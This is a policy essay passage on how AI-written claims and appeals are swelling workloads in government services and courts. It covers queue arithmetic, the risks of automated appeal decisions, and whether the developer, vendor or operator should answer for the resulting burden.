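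A scan of 12 countries started with 2,288 candidate services. A case was included only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and officials or another credible source had blamed AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. In 87% of them, people used AI to write text and did everything else by hand. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

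Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blame AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

These cases don't show how much of the demand AI caused, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim they do. Only 25 of the 84 have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. The cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the search kept only services where someone had blamed AI.

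The American court records are better evidence. According to Shah and Levy, people without lawyers were involved in an average of 23,210 federal civil cases a year up to 2022 and 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts another 29,323 in 2026 as of May. *The New Pro Se*, which analyses about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in the share of cases, from 11.33% to 16.94%. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

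Each case also creates more work. By mid-2025, a self-represented case had an average of 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Together with the rise in cases, this increased total entries per court by 158%. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also had 23% more entries, so AI is probably adding to professionals' paperwork too.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the danger "congested bureaucracy". The effort of writing an appeal used to keep the number of appeals low enough for staff to read. Once that effort disappears, each person has a reason to send more, and everyone waits longer. Economists call this a congestion game, and the same thing happens when drivers all choose the same fast road.

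*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time a reviewer needs for each and *C* the reviewers' total time. Suppose an appeals office has 2,200 staff hours a month and receives 1,000 appeals a month that take two hours each to review. AI then cuts a claimant's work from six hours to one. Appeals rise to 1,500 a month, and because the letters are longer, each takes 2.5 hours to review. The office now needs 3,750 hours a month. After six months it has a backlog of 9,300 hours, so a new appellant has to wait over four months. An operator that published only the hours each claimant spends would report a fall of five-sixths and seem to have solved the problem.

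A longer queue can also discourage people. In the study of Social Security offices, crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to deter people more than the difficulty of travelling or getting information. Some people who started an appeal with AI's help might therefore abandon it while they waited.

Hiring more reviewers may not be enough. Naito shows that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. But appeals can't grow at that rate forever, because only people with an adverse decision can appeal. Medicare Advantage patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, so if every denial led to one appeal, there would be almost nine times as many appeals. The workload therefore has a limit, unless people can appeal repeatedly or send letters of any length.

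Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases in the American courts were taking no longer to finish than before the pandemic, although the number of judges had barely changed. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain on government services as moderate so far. Some of the extra appeals presumably come from people with good cases who would previously have given up, so a longer queue may partly reflect errors that nobody used to count.

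Governments can respond most quickly by restoring barriers to requests and appeals. They had done so in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. But fees and compulsory appointments deter poor people most. Short structured forms and a length limit would reduce the time each appeal takes without charging anyone. If an office still has to ration its attention, mySociety recommends choosing the criteria openly. For example, an appeals office might first hear people whose payments have stopped.

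### Software that decides the appeal

Offices can also use AI to process what AI has written. Governments had introduced AI tools in 21 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually for a single step such as spotting fake medical certificates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could replace standard refusal letters with individual ones that explain what evidence would win an appeal. This could save people a lot of work if the explanation is right.

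If software also decides the appeals, it may clear the queue without correcting the errors. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 people because of false wage records, and the appeals program relies on the same records. It might reject 90 of the appeals within a minute. Waiting time and claimants' hours would be very low, but 90 errors would remain. Naito argues that if a person is accountable for a decision, using one AI system to verify another is not enough, because someone then has to verify the second system. Here too, staff could recheck a random sample of the rejections.

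Automated appeals may also reward people who keep trying. Suppose the program wrongly accepts 2% of unjustified appeals, and a claimant's AI agent sends 50 differently worded versions of one. If the program's decisions were independent, at least one version would succeed 64% of the time. The office could limit the number of attempts, but like platforms' suspensions for unfounded complaints, a limit could also stop people with good cases whom the program had wrongly refused.

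### Who should answer for the figure

The burden depends on the developer who trained the model, the vendor who built it into a product and the operator who runs the appeals office, and their contributions can't always be separated. In the invented trial of two models under two rulebooks, people spent seven hours per error with Model B and a rule requiring four documents. Switching to Model A and requiring only one document cut this to 1.5 hours. If the office changes the model first, the model saves one hour and the rule saves 4.5. If it changes the rule first, the rule saves five hours and the model saves half an hour. The model's share of the improvement therefore depends on the order of the changes, and neither order is more correct.

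The operator should answer to the public for the whole figure because it chose the system, decides what proof to accept, and is the only one of the three that the affected person can usually contact. For public agencies, democratic accountability is another reason. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people who carry moral responsibility within an agency must remain answerable to elected officials. Letting an agency blame its supplier for a six-month wait would weaken that accountability.

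The operator can still hold the vendor and the developer accountable for what they control. A vendor can promise that its product will store the record behind every flag and let staff search for similar cases, and agree to pay a penalty if it doesn't. A developer may not know that an agency is using its model to handle benefit claims, so it can't reasonably be held responsible for how long people wait on the phone. But it can test how often the model acknowledges a mistake and how often it changes a wrong answer when given good evidence, and publish the results. A small council may have little power to demand these terms from a large supplier, so national governments could write them into standard contracts.
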